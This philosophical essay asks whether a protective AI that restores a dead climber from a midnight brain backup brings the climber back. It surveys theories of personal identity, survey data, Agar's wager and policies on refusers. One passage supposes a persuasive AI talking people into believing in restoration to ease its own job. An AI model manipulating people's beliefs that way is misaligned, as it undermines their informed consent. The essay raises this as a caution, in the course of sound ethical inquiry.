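The best-known objection to survival by copying concerns branching, in which the original and the copy are alive at the same time. Suppose the AI restores the climber by mistake at two o'clock, while the climber is still alive on the rock. At three the climber loses a handhold and falls. The climber may be glad that the copy, who is a few miles away and remembers the climber's childhood, will look after the family, but is still about to die. The copy will not feel the impact and could live for decades without learning of it.

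Chalmers sets out an argument of this kind about a man called Dave and his digital copy. Applied to the climber, the argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. If the AI runs the backup while the climber is alive, the person it makes is not the climber.
2. If that person is not the climber, then neither is the person the AI makes by the same procedure after the climber's death.
3. So restoration after death does not bring the climber back.

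The first premise seems obvious to most people. The second is hard to reject because a death on a distant cliff doesn't change how the AI builds the new person or what that person is like. Anyone who thinks restoration works has to reject one of these premises.

Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory offers a way to reject the second. It holds that a person survives as whichever later being continues them most closely, provided it is close enough. That is the person on the cliff while the climber is alive, and the restored person once the climber is dead. This fits what many people would say about the two cases, but it makes survival oddly sensitive to timing. Suppose the AI finishes the restoration at five past three. If the climber died at three, the climber has survived. But if the climber lives until ten past, the restored person has already been someone else for five minutes, and the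 climber does not survive. The restored person could be atom for atom the same in both cases. Chalmers notes that some philosophers find it unacceptable for survival to depend on outside facts like this.

Many psychological theorists use a stricter rule, on which a later person is the original only if nobody else alive at that time is psychologically continuous with the original. Restoration after death passes this test. But if the AI restores the climber from a backup while the climber is still alive on a ledge with two broken legs, neither the restored person nor the person on the ledge is the original climber. The climber ceases to exist when the restoration finishes, and a new person with the same broken legs carries on without noticing. Olson points out that, under this rule, Martians could end anyone's existence by secretly copying that person's mind. Defenders could add that the person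 with the original body takes priority, but they would then have to explain why the body matters when there is a copy but not when the copy is all that remains.

David Lewis avoided these results by counting people differently. He thought a person is made up of stages over time, as a road is made up of stretches, and two roads can share a stretch before they fork. Similarly, if the AI runs the backup while the climber is alive, there were always two people, who shared every stage until midnight. Nobody has to be identical to two people. But then the number of people asleep in the climber's bed on Monday depends on what the AI does on Tuesday. Olson adds that the theory makes survival partly a matter of how people use the word "person", because it implies that there are also beings made of one person's past and a stranger's future, and nobody cares whether those survive.

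Lewis's forking roads also suggest that the fork comes at midnight, when the AI makes the record, rather than when the AI uses it, as the argument about a living original assumes. Even if the AI waits until the climber is dead, nothing the climber thought or felt that day affects the restored person's mind. The person who falls and the person who wakes up are both continuations of the midnight climber, though they don't overlap in time. Whether the original is still alive may therefore matter less than either side assumes, and the age of the backup may matter more. Scanning the brain after death, if enough of it survived the fall, would avoid the earlier fork.

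One can also reject the first premise and say that both people are the climber. Wiley and Koene (2015) recommend this view in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*. On this view, which Michael Cerullo calls branching identity, a mind can split into several descendants with an equal claim to the original's identity. Cerullo suggests that consciousness continues in any copy that keeps at least half of the original's psychological structure. He points to patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons have disconnected. On some interpretations, these patients have two streams of consciousness where there was one. The standard objection is that one thing cannot be two things. Cerullo responds by giving up strict numerical identity and asking only whether consciousness continues. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* instead distinguishes types from tokens,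 so that two people can be the same in the way two copies of a book are.

Branching identity gives a climber who is backed up at midnight good reason to expect a future after a fatal fall at three o'clock. It gives the same climber much less reason at three, when they are on a separate branch from the backup and about to die. Cerullo deliberately leaves open how his theory applies to copies made or started at different times, as they would be with a nightly backup.

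### If identity is not what matters

Derek Parfit thought that people in this dispute were worrying about the wrong thing. Suppose surgeons put each half of someone's brain into a different body. People can live with half a brain, so if only one recipient lived, that recipient would seem to be the original person. If both live, they can't both be the original, who on the strict rule has ceased to exist. But it would be absurd for the patient to ask the surgeons to destroy one half in order to survive. Parfit concluded that people should want someone in the future to be psychologically connected and continuous with them, which he called relation R, and that they have no reason to want identity for its own sake. Restoration can provide relation R whether or not the restored person is the climber.

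Parfit tested this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with a story about a faulty teletransporter. The machine scans a traveller on Earth without destroying him and creates a replica on Mars. The scan damages the traveller's heart, and he will die within days. He talks to the replica, who loves the same wife and children and will carry on his work. Parfit called this the branch-line case because the traveller on Earth is on a short branch that will soon end. Most people think he faces an ordinary death, but Parfit argued that his situation is about as good as ordinary survival.

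Part of his argument involves a sleeping pill that prevents a person from remembering the last half-hour before falling asleep. Someone who has taken it and is still awake is also on a branch line, because the person who wakes up in the morning will continue from an earlier point and won't remember these thoughts. People who take such pills don't think they are about to die. The climber has been in a similar position since midnight, with up to fifteen hours to lose instead of half an hour.

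The comparison is the best answer to the worry that the falling climber gets left behind, but it has a weak point, because after the pill the same brain wakes up in the same bed. Someone who accepts the narrow view or the biological view can say that this is why the pill is harmless. Parfit would reply that keeping the same brain matters only for the mental life it supports. The two sides then disagree about what is worth wanting, and more neuroscience would probably not help.

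Hayworth tries to explain away the feeling that something more is at stake. He distinguishes the memory self, which includes skills, habits and temperament as well as remembered events, from the point-of-view self, which is whatever the person is conscious of at a given moment. He argues that the point-of-view self contains very little and differs little between people. A hiker alone in the woods could have a stroke that destroyed the ability to understand speech and not notice until someone spoke. Clive Wearing, a musician with severe amnesia, keeps writing in his notebook that he has just become conscious for the first time, but can seem entirely normal while playing the piano. Hayworth thinks the sense of a unique self that is always present is an illusion that arises because people can recall their memories so quickly. If the memory self is what makes someone a particular person, a good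 copy preserves everything distinctive about them.

Hayworth imagines a researcher who will make an exact copy of a man called John and then stick a large pin into one of the two men. Before the copying, John says he doesn't mind which man it is, because he can find no reason to choose. After the copying, the researcher announces that John A will get the pin. John A is afraid and John B is relieved, although neither knows which of them is the original. Hayworth takes this to show that people are illogical about the self, because nothing important has changed since John said he didn't mind.

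Before the copying, though, one man could expect to be continued by both John A and John B. Afterwards there are two men, and in ten minutes' time only John A will remember being John A now. Hayworth can reply that the two men share so much that a few minutes of memory are too trivial to justify such a large difference in fear. That reply is fair on his theory, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks that pain matters to the person who feels it, however little they remember. John is also fictional, so his calm answer before the copying shows only what Hayworth finds natural.

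Olson, by contrast, finds it natural to think that copying a mind does not preserve everything that matters in survival. He imagines kidnappers who will copy his mind into a computer and then torture either the copy or the man with his body. If copying preserved everything that matters, he ought to be indifferent, but he would much rather they tortured the copy. He suspects that if he were completely selfish, he would not care about the copy at all. He is not very confident about this, and grants that he may be wrong about what is in his own interest. *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism* (Olson 2022) again treats it as a separate question whether uploading could be just as good for people even if it did not move them into a computer.

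### Would replacing the brain slowly be safer?

Many people who would not let a machine scan and destroy their brain are more comfortable with replacing it a little at a time. Chalmers imagines replacing 1% of someone's brain with artificial circuits every month for 100 months. It is hard to believe that the person dies in any particular month, so they seem to survive the whole process. He leans towards thinking that people could also survive destructive scanning, but he would hesitate to try it and considers gradual replacement the safest method.

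Wiley and Koene argue that this preference makes no sense. They compare both methods with a third, in which tiny artificial neurons enter the brain, learn what each natural neuron does, and then all take over at the flip of a switch. They suppose that every method produces exactly the same artificial brain, so the methods differ only in how they produce it.

They start with scanning and instant replacement, which differ in how far the new brain is from the old one. Even inside the skull, a replacement has to sit perhaps 10 to 100 microns from the neuron it replaces. Across a whole brain, those distances add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres. It would be strange if a person could survive a move of a few microns but not a few metres. Either survival would have to stop at an exact distance, or there would have to be a range of distances over which the new brain housed a mixture of the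 old person and someone new.

Wiley and Koene next compare instant replacement with slow replacement, which differs only in speed. Even the slow version is quicker than it sounds, since finishing in 100 days would mean replacing 10,000 neurons every second. Here too, someone who thinks that speed matters has to accept either a sharp limit above which the person dies or a gradual shift from survival to death as the speed increases. Wiley and Koene conclude that people survive all three methods or none of them, and they favour the view that people survive all three. Most of their argument supports only the first of these claims, so someone who was already sure that scanning kills could use it to reject gradual replacement.

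Weber replies that the speed of replacement often matters for ordinary objects. A car that gets one new part at each service is still the same car. If a mechanic threw out every part overnight and built the same model from new ones, the owner would have a different car. Weber argues that this is because an object has to cause its own continued existence, which philosophers call immanent causation. New parts can join this process once the existing parts have incorporated them, but this takes time.

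Weber illustrates this with an object made of 100 parts, in which a new part counts as old after three units of time. If one part changes per unit of time, only three parts are new at any moment, so 97% of the parts producing the object's next state are old. At five parts per unit the figure is 85%, and at ten it is 70%. It is zero if all the parts change at once, and also zero for restoration from a backup. He compares restoration to rebuilding a Michelangelo statue that crumbled long ago, which he thinks would produce only a replica, even if the original stone were used.

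Weber has shown that it is reasonable to trust gradual replacement but not copying. This doesn't show that copying kills, because his argument assumes that people survive only if their brains do, which someone who accepts Parfit's view or the wide psychological view would deny. He also has to accept that in some cases between slow and fast replacement, it is indefinite whether the person survived, a conclusion Wiley and Koene found very implausible. He thinks everyone already accepts such cases for cars and ships, and that they seem impossible for people only because nobody can imagine half-surviving from the inside.

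Such cases could arise during repair. If the fall destroyed a small part of the climber's brain, the AI could rebuild that part from the midnight backup, and few people would doubt that the climber had survived. If it rebuilt 95% of the brain, the operation would effectively be a restoration. On Weber's account, the AI should keep as much of the original tissue as it can and add the rebuilt tissue slowly.

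Gradual replacement would not help a climber whose artificial brain was still inside the skull, because a bad enough fall would destroy it and the AI would have to copy the climber from a backup. But Chalmers and Olson both describe versions in which the replacement parts are in a computer and communicate with the body by radio. Eventually, all of the person's thinking happens in the computer. If that computer were in a safe building, the climber could fall off the cliff and lose only a body. The AI would not need the backup, there would be no gap, and nobody would have branched. The climber would have to trust the gradual procedure, though, and people who accept the biological view would say the animal on the cliff was the climber and has died.

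### How the theories compare

The table assumes that the AI uses the midnight backup, that the copy is accurate, and that the restored person is conscious.

| Theory | Repair | Restoration after death | Restoration while the original is alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity, wide view with a rule against branching | The climber survives | The climber survives | Neither person is the climber |
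| Psychological continuity, narrow view | The climber survives if enough of the brain does | The climber is dead and someone new wakes up | The original is the climber |
| Biological view (Olson) | The climber survives | The climber is dead and someone new wakes up | The original is the climber |
| Soul or further fact | The climber probably survives | Nobody can tell | At most one is the climber, probably the original |
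| Closest continuer (Nozick) | The climber survives | The climber survives if the copy is close enough | The original is the climber |
| Overlapping persons (Lewis) | The climber survives | One person continues from midnight, but the one who falls arguably does not | There were two people all along |
| Branching identity (Cerullo) | The climber survives | The midnight climber continues, though Cerullo leaves delayed copies open | Both continue the midnight climber |
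| Identity is not what matters (Parfit) | As good as ordinary survival | About as good as ordinary survival | Both people carry on what matters from midnight |

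## Whose view of survival should the AI act on?

The protective AI has to decide how much to rely on the midnight backup before anyone has settled which theory of survival is right. If it wrongly treats restoration as survival, it will let people die while believing that it brings them back. It could also wrongly treat restoration as death and forbid climbs on which even a fatal fall would erase less than a day of the climber's memories.

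### How much people disagree

The best evidence on what philosophers think comes from the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which seems to be the latest edition. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* reports that, of the 1,575 philosophers who answered a question about whether a traveller survives the teletransporter, about 35% accepted or leaned towards survival and 40% towards death. Of the 1,016 who answered a question about uploading, in which a digital emulation replaces the brain, 27% chose survival and 54% chose death. Many of the rest were undecided or thought there was no fact of the matter.

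Uploading probably did worse because it also raises doubt about whether a computer program could be conscious. In the same survey, 44% favoured a psychological view of personal identity, more than chose survival in either case. Some of them presumably think a person's psychology has to continue in the same brain.

People who work on preserving the dead are more hopeful, but they disagree too. McKenzie and colleagues asked 22 biostasis practitioners whether the best possible emulation would be a genuine revival for them personally. Sixteen at least leaned towards yes, five at least leaned towards no, and one was unsure. The researchers told anyone who would never want biostasis for themselves to answer as someone they knew who had signed up for it, which probably increased the number of yes answers. In an earlier survey of cryonicists, only about half thought an emulation would be them in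 the ways that matter.

Studies of the public mostly measure whether people like the idea of uploading, not whether they believe they would survive it. Mou, Lan and Lu (2025), in *Emerging Media Use and Acceptance of Digital Immortality*, surveyed 462 Chinese adults with an average age of about 24. Respondents had mixed feelings about digital immortality but disliked physical immortality more. The definition they were given said that the transfer lets a person "continue to exist in a digital world", which assumes that the person survives. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* found that beliefs about the afterlife predict approval of uploading. The story it used also assumes survival, since it ends with a researcher's body collapsing and the researcher waking up inside a computer.

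Experiments that ask directly about copies have had conflicting results. In some, many participants accept that one person can continue as two. In others, most choose only one candidate as the person who continues, as soon as they have any reason to prefer it. These results don't give a protective AI a consensus to act on.

### Putting a number on the doubt

Someone who is unsure doesn't have to choose a theory. They can estimate how probable it is that the restored person would be them, which is their credence in survival. Suppose a climb carries a 1 in 100 chance of a fatal fall and the backup is certain to work. For a climber with a credence of 50%, the chance of permanent death is

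1/100 × (1 − 0.5) = 1/200

The backup halves the danger, so it is about as useful as a rope that holds in half of all falls. If the backup had only a 90% chance of working, the climber's chance of surviving a fatal fall would drop from 50% to 45% (0.9 × 0.5).

This matters a great deal for how much freedom revival can buy. Suppose the AI forbids anything with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of permanent death. With a perfectly reliable backup, the most dangerous climb it would allow depends on the credence it uses:

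| Credence in survival | Highest chance of a fatal fall the AI would allow |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 500 |
| 90% | 1 in 100 |
| 99% | 1 in 10 |
| 100% | No limit |

Most of the extra freedom comes at very high credences. Someone who knows that philosophers are split needn't settle on 50%, but it is hard to see how they could still be 99% sure. At more modest credences, the AI would allow somewhat more dangerous climbs than before but still forbid the worst ones.

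The calculation assumes that the restored person either is or isn't the climber. Someone who agrees with Parfit that identity is not what matters could instead use an estimate of how much restoration would preserve of what they care about.

### Agar's wager

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks this sort of doubt is enough to make uploading irrational. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (2011), he names his argument after John Searle, who imagined a person in a room answering questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without knowing a word of the language. Searle thought a computer running a program was in the same position, manipulating symbols without understanding them.

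Agar imagines a healthy person who can upload their mind, but only by destroying their brain. If computers can think, the person will live longer and become far more intelligent. If Searle is right that computers can't think, the person will die and a mindless machine will take their place. Someone who declines misses the largest benefits, but they stay alive either way and get more modest enhancements that leave the brain intact. Agar argues that someone who thinks there is even a 20% chance that Searle is right has enough reason to decline.

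That conclusion depends on how good an uploaded life would be. If death counts as zero, an 80% chance of an uploaded life is worth more than a certain biological life whenever the uploaded life is more than 1.25 times as good. Agar replies that the additional benefits would not mean much to the people choosing. Most people would rather have a one in ten chance of $1 million than a one in a thousand chance of $100 million, although the average winnings are the same. Similarly, a long and healthy biological life would already give people most of what they want.

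Levy (2011), in *Searle's Wager*, objected to an earlier version of Agar's argument, in which any chance of death made uploading irrational. Too many ordinary actions carry some chance of death for that rule to guide anyone. Levy also thought uploading was less likely to kill than Agar supposed.

According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), Agar accepted that the size of the probability matters but argued that it is still too high. He reasoned that people should take seriously that they might be wrong when equally well-informed opponents disagree. He imagined an omniscient being who gives you a small cash prize if your main philosophical beliefs are true and kills you if they are false. Agar is fairly sure that everything is physical, but he would not bet his life on it. The article objects that this only restates the wager, which seems right.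 The prize is also deliberately small, so the example can't show that a large benefit would never be worth the risk.

Agar expected a poll of philosophers of mind to show some hostility to Searle's argument. But in the 2020 survey, which was not limited to philosophers of mind, 67% of the philosophers who answered said that the Chinese room does not understand, and only 18% said that it does. Someone can agree with Searle about the room and still think that a different kind of computer could be conscious. In the same survey, 39% leaned towards thinking that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 27% leaned against. Even so, a 20% credence that an emulation would not be conscious looks quite modest. This worry would matter much less if the AI restored the climber in a living body.

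### When the death has already happened

A midnight backup that leaves the brain unharmed changes the wager, because the climber gives up nothing when the AI makes it. By the time the AI uses the backup, the climber has nothing left to lose, like Gäb's dying person. Agar himself accepts that uploading could be rational for someone with terminal cancer. Many members of the public seem to agree. Thornton told participants the stories of two fictional uploaded people and found that a growing number would upload if their body were dying.

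A climber who would have stayed at home without a backup is betting a healthy life on restoration. The AI can also make this bet on the climber's behalf. Suppose it would normally send a drone to catch someone who slipped, but doesn't send it because a backup exists. It has then exchanged a certain rescue for a doubtful one. The climber may have asked it to do that, but the existence of a backup is not a good enough reason by itself.

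A person with a backup has nothing to lose only if the restored life would also be worth living. McKenzie and colleagues mention the danger of having your mind run on a system controlled by someone who does not care about your interests. This should worry people more if they think the emulation would be them, because someone who is certain it would be a stranger has no selfish reason to fear what happens to it.

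### Three policies for the AI

The AI could act on its own best theory of survival, on the most cautious theory, or on each person's theory.

It would make sense for the AI to act on its own theory of survival if it were much better at philosophy than people are. Agar suspects moderately enhanced humans would still find consciousness mysterious, but he allows that a vastly more intelligent mind might solve the problem. Even then, the AI would have no ordinary way to discover a mistake, because restored people would thank it for saving their lives whether its theory was right or wrong. Agar thinks an upload's assurances prove no more than those of a subprime lender who tells home buyers they will easily manage the repayments.

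Public opinion would not reveal the mistake either. Mandik (2015), in *Metaphysical Daring as a Posthuman Survival Strategy*, compares Mary, who makes backups because she believes she can survive through them, with Bob, who refuses. After both die, the person restored from Mary's record shares her belief and keeps making backups, while nobody is restored who shares Bob's doubts. Believers therefore tend to outnumber doubters over time, whether or not they are right. If the AI polled the population after a few centuries and found that almost everyone believed in restoration, that would be very little evidence that people survive it.

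The most cautious policy would treat restoration as death when the AI decides which climbs to allow, but would still restore someone who had already died, in case it works. The AI can consistently do both, but the backup would then have no effect on what people were free to do, and the original conflict between safety and liberty would remain. If the AI took every theory seriously, it might even forbid deep-cooling operations, because they stop the brain's activity. Levy's objection applies here too. The AI would have to ignore some unlikely theories, and choosing which ones requires a judgement of its own.

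The third policy is to use the climber's own credence that being restored from a backup counts as survival. A climber who is 90% sure could take a more dangerous route than one who is 50% sure. The AI would not need to solve the philosophical problem, and people would not lose their freedom because of a theory they reject. But if restoration is really death, the policy lets the most mistaken people take the greatest risks.

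A soft paternalist would stop Mill's man to warn him about the bridge, because he doesn't know it is unsafe. The AI might have a similar reason to stop a climber with a false theory of survival. But they may still disagree after the AI has told the climber everything it knows about backups, including the best arguments on each side. The climber is then taking an informed gamble, which a soft paternalist would allow.

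The AI would have to be careful about how it informed people, though. Its job is easier if people believe they would survive by being restored from a backup, because it then has fewer dangers to prevent. A very persuasive AI could make almost everyone confident of this and then say that it was only respecting their views.

### Could people's attitudes settle the matter?

Some philosophers offer a stronger reason for using each person's theory, which is that the person's attitudes may help make it true. David Braddon-Mitchell, Caroline West and Kristie Miller have developed versions of this view, usually called conventionalism. In *Conativism about Personal Identity*, Braddon-Mitchell and Miller describe two people who disagree about a teletransporter. Martha thinks she would survive it, but Phyllida, who cares about keeping her body, thinks she would not. They agree about how the machine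 works and what "survive" means, and neither believes in souls. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller find it hard to see what fact the two women could still be disagreeing about.

They conclude that both women can be right about themselves. Several relations connect a person today with someone tomorrow, including having the same body and having a continuous psychology. The two are the same person if they are connected by the relation that today's person cares about in the right way, for example by looking forward to tomorrow's experiences as their own. On this view, Martha survives because she cares about psychological continuity, and the machine kills Phyllida because she cares about physical continuity. Most people would reverse the second explanation and say that Phyllida fears the machine because it would kill her.

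If this is right, the AI would need the third policy to judge correctly who survives, not just to handle disagreement politely. An AI that treated Phyllida's restoration as survival would be wrong about Phyllida, even if the same treatment were correct for Martha. But the AI could not rely on what people declared. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller stress that nobody can choose these attitudes at will, so a climber who professed faith in restoration just to get a permit would still die in the fall. They also require that a person could still care about the relation while perfectly rational and aware of the relevant facts. The AI would therefore have to find out what climbers really cared about, and whether they would still care about it after learning more.

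The attitudes can also change. Suppose a climber is relaxed about restoration at breakfast but, while falling from a cliff later that day, no longer sees the person who will wake up tomorrow as a continuation of themselves. According to Braddon-Mitchell and Miller, each stage of a life determines who counts as the same person only from its own point of view. The restored person could therefore be the same person as the climber at breakfast but not the same person as the one who fell. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller are willing to accept such results, but the AI still has to decide whether to send its drone. It would probably have to rely on what the climber thought when choosing to take the risk, as people do with other kinds of consent.

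Conventionalists also disagree about whose attitudes count. Longenecker argues in *Community-Made Selves* that the community's attitudes matter too. He imagines Seika, who thinks people survive teletransportation and moves to a place where everyone else thinks they don't. She knows the local custom but signs a year's lease without mentioning her own view. Three months later she teletransports, and the landlord gives her flat to someone else. Longenecker thinks the landlord is within his rights, because the name on the lease refers to someone who would not survive the trip. When two people know they disagree, he thinks they have to negotiate what words like "I" and "you" refer to.

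The lease shows that the community has a say over contracts. It is less clear that a landlord has a say over whether Seika should fear the machine. Longenecker replies that other people's well-being can also depend on whether she survives. He gives the example of a mother who believes teletransportation will kill her child and would be devastated by the trip. But the mother could be devastated even if she were wrong, so her distress seems to be a reason to consider her feelings, not a reason to think she helps decide who survives.

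If Longenecker is right, conventionalism supports the third policy less clearly and gives the AI an unusual kind of power. If the AI restored everyone, called them by their old names and gave them back their homes, people would gradually learn to treat restoration as survival, and their new customs would help make it survival. The AI's theory would then be true partly because the AI had acted on it. This is a good reason to let people argue about whether restoration is survival before the AI makes it routine.

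### People who refuse a backup

Some people will not want a backup. They may think the restored person would be an impostor, they may belong to a religion that forbids restoration, or they may fear what someone could do with a record of their mind. A climber might refuse because a backup would spoil the thrill. The AI could make a backup anyway, restore the person anyway, or let them take fewer risks than other people.

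The argument for overriding a refusal is that the person refusing may be wrong and die as a result. Hayworth imagines future generations looking back in disbelief at people who had the technology to preserve their brains and rejected it. Mandik discusses a case from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which radiation from colliding neutron stars is about to destroy all life on Earth. People who already live as software offer to upload those with biological bodies, who refuse because they don't think uploading is survival, and die. Mandik notes that their deaths removed one side of the argument without refuting it.

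Restoring someone against their will could go wrong even if the procedure worked perfectly. Longenecker describes Orin, who believes that teletransportation is death but lives among people who use it for travel. They find him unconscious and teletransport him to hospital, as they would anyone else. The man who wakes up believes that Orin is dead and starts calling himself Jurgen. He says that he is less than a year old and has never been to school. One practitioner surveyed by McKenzie and colleagues similarly said that an accurate emulation of someone who objected to uploading would probably be distressed to learn what it was, unless the person had made peace with the idea beforehand.

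If Orin was right, the hospital trip killed him and created a new person who carries a burden he did not choose; if not, Orin is alive but convinced that he isn't Orin. On Braddon-Mitchell and Miller's theory, restoring someone like Orin could not save him, because his attitudes make restoration death for him. Forced restoration therefore benefits the refuser only if the refuser is wrong, and it overrides their wishes either way. Many countries let competent adults refuse a blood transfusion on religious grounds, even when they will die without it. The AI has at least as much reason to respect a refusal of restoration, because doctors know that the person who gets the blood will be the same patient.

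Making a secret backup but promising not to use it is a milder intrusion, and it would keep the person's options open in case they changed their mind. But someone who changes their mind can ask for a backup then, so they would lose out only if they died first. With a secret backup, the AI would hold a complete record of the person's mind against their wishes, and anyone who stole the record could bring them back. Compulsory backup would also be strange in a proposal meant to protect people without running their lives.

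The AI should ask everyone in advance. Orin's rescuers did not know what he believed, but a protective AI would have had years to find out. If someone dies without answering, it seems better to restore them, since silence is weak evidence of an objection and they could lose everything if the AI wrongly leaves them dead.

### Should refusers have less freedom?

If the AI applies the same limit on permanent death to everyone, people without backups will be allowed to do less. Under the 1 in 1,000 limit, a climber who has a backup and is 90% confident that being revived from it would count as survival could attempt a route with a 1 in 100 chance of a fatal fall. A climber who refused a backup could not. The AI could defend this by pointing out that, on each climber's own view of survival, the route is ten times as likely to permanently kill the one without a backup.

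Even so, people would lose freedom because of their religious or philosophical convictions. Some would accept backups they believed were worthless or wrong just to be allowed to climb, and it would be hard to call that consent. A refuser who understands the danger is also like Mill's man who knows the bridge is damaged, and a soft paternalist would let them both continue. Only a hard paternalist AI would treat people unequally, by relaxing its rules for those who accept backups and keeping them for everyone else. It could reduce the inequality by offering refusers protection they do accept, such as a rope, a drone or repair of the original body.

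Other people can also exploit a refusal to be revived. In Richard Morgan's novel *Altered Carbon* (2002), most people carry an implant that records their mind, so a murder victim can often return in another body and help the police. Catholics refuse to return on religious grounds, which makes them safer to murder because they cannot come back to identify the killer. In such a world, the AI would have good reason to guard refusers more closely than other people, but the restrictions should fall on would-be murderers. Telling Catholics to stay at home would punish them for a danger others created. The AI could also keep the list of refusers secret, so that killers would not know whom to target.

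In the novel, a proposed law would let the police revive Catholics as witnesses. Its purpose is to catch murderers and protect other people, so it would not be paternalistic. That makes it harder to dismiss than forced restoration for the victim's own good, particularly if the killer is likely to kill again. But the law would achieve much less with nightly backups, because a witness restored from a midnight backup would not remember a murder that happened the next afternoon.

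## What is lost when someone comes back from an earlier copy?

If the restored climber really is the climber who fell, the death does much less harm than an ordinary one, but it still does some. The climber has lost the fifteen hours since midnight and may have died in pain, and the people the climber dealt with that day remember things the climber doesn't.

### From five months to a whole adult life

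Schwitzgebel's *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* examines these losses by varying the age of the backup. After a parachuting accident, Shriya is restored from a five-month-old backup and feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke in August. Her companion Alaleh tells her the main news, and she has to retake her knitting course. Schwitzgebel compares this to a video game character losing some progress and returning to a save point. He thinks it is different enough from ordinary death to need another word.

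Schwitzgebel then supposes that Shriya could not afford a backup for ten years, died at thirty-five and came back as she was at twenty-five. In another version, her last backup dates from when she was five. That would be much more like death, because the new Shriya would be nothing like the old one and would probably grow into a very different person. He concludes that for such beings, death and being the same person would both be matters of degree.

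Shriya is an AI person, but Schwitzgebel stipulates that her emotions and thinking are roughly human, so what she loses by forgetting is a fair guide to what a human would lose. Her case is a worse guide to what would happen to a human's body, because she gets a new robotic one, whereas an AI restoring a human from a ten-year-old backup would have to decide how old to make the body. A younger body might partly compensate for the lost decade. But a parent whose last backup was made before their child was born would come home to a child they had never met, and a husband whose wife came back as a five-year-old would lose his marriage.

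Wiley and Koene point out that nobody thinks a child dies by becoming an adult, although an old person may remember nothing of childhood. A child's habits and attachments help shape the adult even after the memories fade. Going back from thirty-five to five is almost a death because nothing about the adult shapes the restored child. Someone could be certain that the five-year-old is Shriya and still think she has lost nearly as much as she would by dying. On this view, survival is all or nothing and only the loss comes in degrees. This claim is weaker than Schwitzgebel's, but it still means that a protective AI can't treat every restoration as equally good.

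The time since the last backup is only a rough guide to how much a person loses. Five years is half of a ten-year-old's life, and one afternoon can include a wedding. Even so, the AI would sometimes need to compare losses. Schwitzgebel imagines firefighters who can save either two ordinary humans or Shriya and Alaleh, whose backups are seven months old. He thinks they should probably save the humans, but leaves open what they should do if the backups were ten years old. A protective AI in that position would have a reason to give priority to people who had refused backups, because they would lose the most. People with backups might resent that, and Schwitzgebel worries that always putting irreplaceable people first would deny AI persons fully equal rights.

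### A small death or a forgotten party?

In *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, the economist Robin Hanson asks his audience to imagine that, at the start of a party, they take a drug that will stop them from ever remembering it. Near the end, they could think they are about to die, since the person who wakes up the next day won't remember the party. Or they could think they will carry on the next day and just won't remember it.

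Hanson expects emulated people, whom he calls ems, to split off short-term copies that do one task and then end. These copies could take either attitude, but he predicts that they will see themselves as part of a larger person who won't remember this part, "not because it's philosophically correct" but because it helps them get along. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of his book on ems, this could happen because the ems who feel this way will volunteer to be copied and the economy will leave the others behind. Their calm would then be a product of selection, like the belief in backups that spreads in Mandik's example, so it would be poor evidence that they lose nothing. Hanson is also less sure than his prediction suggests. In an interview with Fitch, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, he says he has struggled to work out how ems will feel about copies of themselves.

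Many people have been to a party like Hanson's. Zorumski explains in *Will Heavy Drinking Really Cause Forgetfulness?* that someone in an alcoholic blackout is awake and may hold a conversation or even drive, but remembers little or nothing the next day. A former heavy drinker writing for AlterNet (2014) estimated losing over 3,600 hours, or 151 days, to blackouts over ten years. That is about as long as Shriya's gap, but the drinker forgot more waking time, since Shriya presumably slept for some of hers. The writer compares the lost time to a long, intermittent nap or coma, not to a series of deaths.

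However, the drinker lost those months a few hours at a time and kept everything in between. Amnesia is also rarely complete. After a blackout, the drinker still has the same brain, and the evening may have changed it in ways that don't depend on remembering. Restoring someone from a backup removes those changes too, so Shriya has to learn to knit again, while someone with amnesia might still be able to do it.

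On the other hand, Shriya would have forgotten most of those five months anyway. *The Slow Death of the Self* (Fight Aging!, 2016) estimates that people forget 98% of what they experience within a few weeks. If that is even roughly right, she would have kept about three days' worth of memories from the 150 days. But those memories would have included the most important parts, and the article concludes that ordinary forgetting is worse than people admit.

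The usual objection to Hanson's comparison is that the person who lives through the gap has no future. In *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, Karnofsky describes someone who orders a temporary copy of themselves to help with a report, then wakes up in a hotel room and realizes they are the copy. The permanent version explains over a video call that they will go to sleep tonight and carry on tomorrow, without the memories of this day. The copy replies, "I still think this might be dying." McKenzie and colleagues note that people who expect emulation to work also disagree about this. Some regard every branch as a distinct person whose ending is a death, while others think deleting a branch can be acceptable as long as the memories persist.

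If the restored person is the climber, then the climber survives with a kind of amnesia about the gap, but whatever they came to want or understand during it is gone. Suppose that halfway up the cliff, the climber decides to forgive a brother they have not spoken to for years and to ring him. The person who wakes from the midnight backup has not made that decision and may never make it. If someone forgets a decision they made at a party, a friend might remind them, but on the cliff only the AI could have heard it, and only if the climber said it aloud. Even if the AI passes it on, learning that you once decided to forgive your brother is not the same as forgiving him.

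The climber also loses anything the fall could have taught them. In *My hour of memoryless lucidity*, a patient describes waking from sedation after dental surgery with almost no short-term memory and asking the same few questions about every two minutes. A person put back into the same state may well do the same thing. The restored climber still has the plan they had at midnight and could reach for the same loose hold the next afternoon, unless someone tells them what happened.

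### Does pain count if nobody remembers it?

The climber might die on impact, or after two hours in agony at the foot of the cliff, having told the AI to keep its drones away. Either way, the climber who wakes from the midnight backup feels fine and remembers none of it, so the pain may seem to no longer matter.

Parfit's case "My Past or Future Operations", from *Reasons and Persons*, explains part of the temptation. A patient needs a safe but extremely painful operation and has to stay conscious to help the surgeon. Afterwards, a drug makes patients forget it. The patient wakes up in hospital and asks a nurse whether the operation has happened yet. The nurse isn't sure whether this is the patient who had a ten-hour operation yesterday or the one who will have a one-hour operation later today. Parfit says he would much prefer to be the first patient, and most people agree, although that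 means more pain in total.

Like the first patient, the restored climber will naturally be relieved that the pain is over, but this relief doesn't show that the pain was harmless. The first patient still suffered for ten hours and, if asked two days earlier, would have chosen the short operation. At breakfast, the climber is in that earlier position, with the pain still to come.

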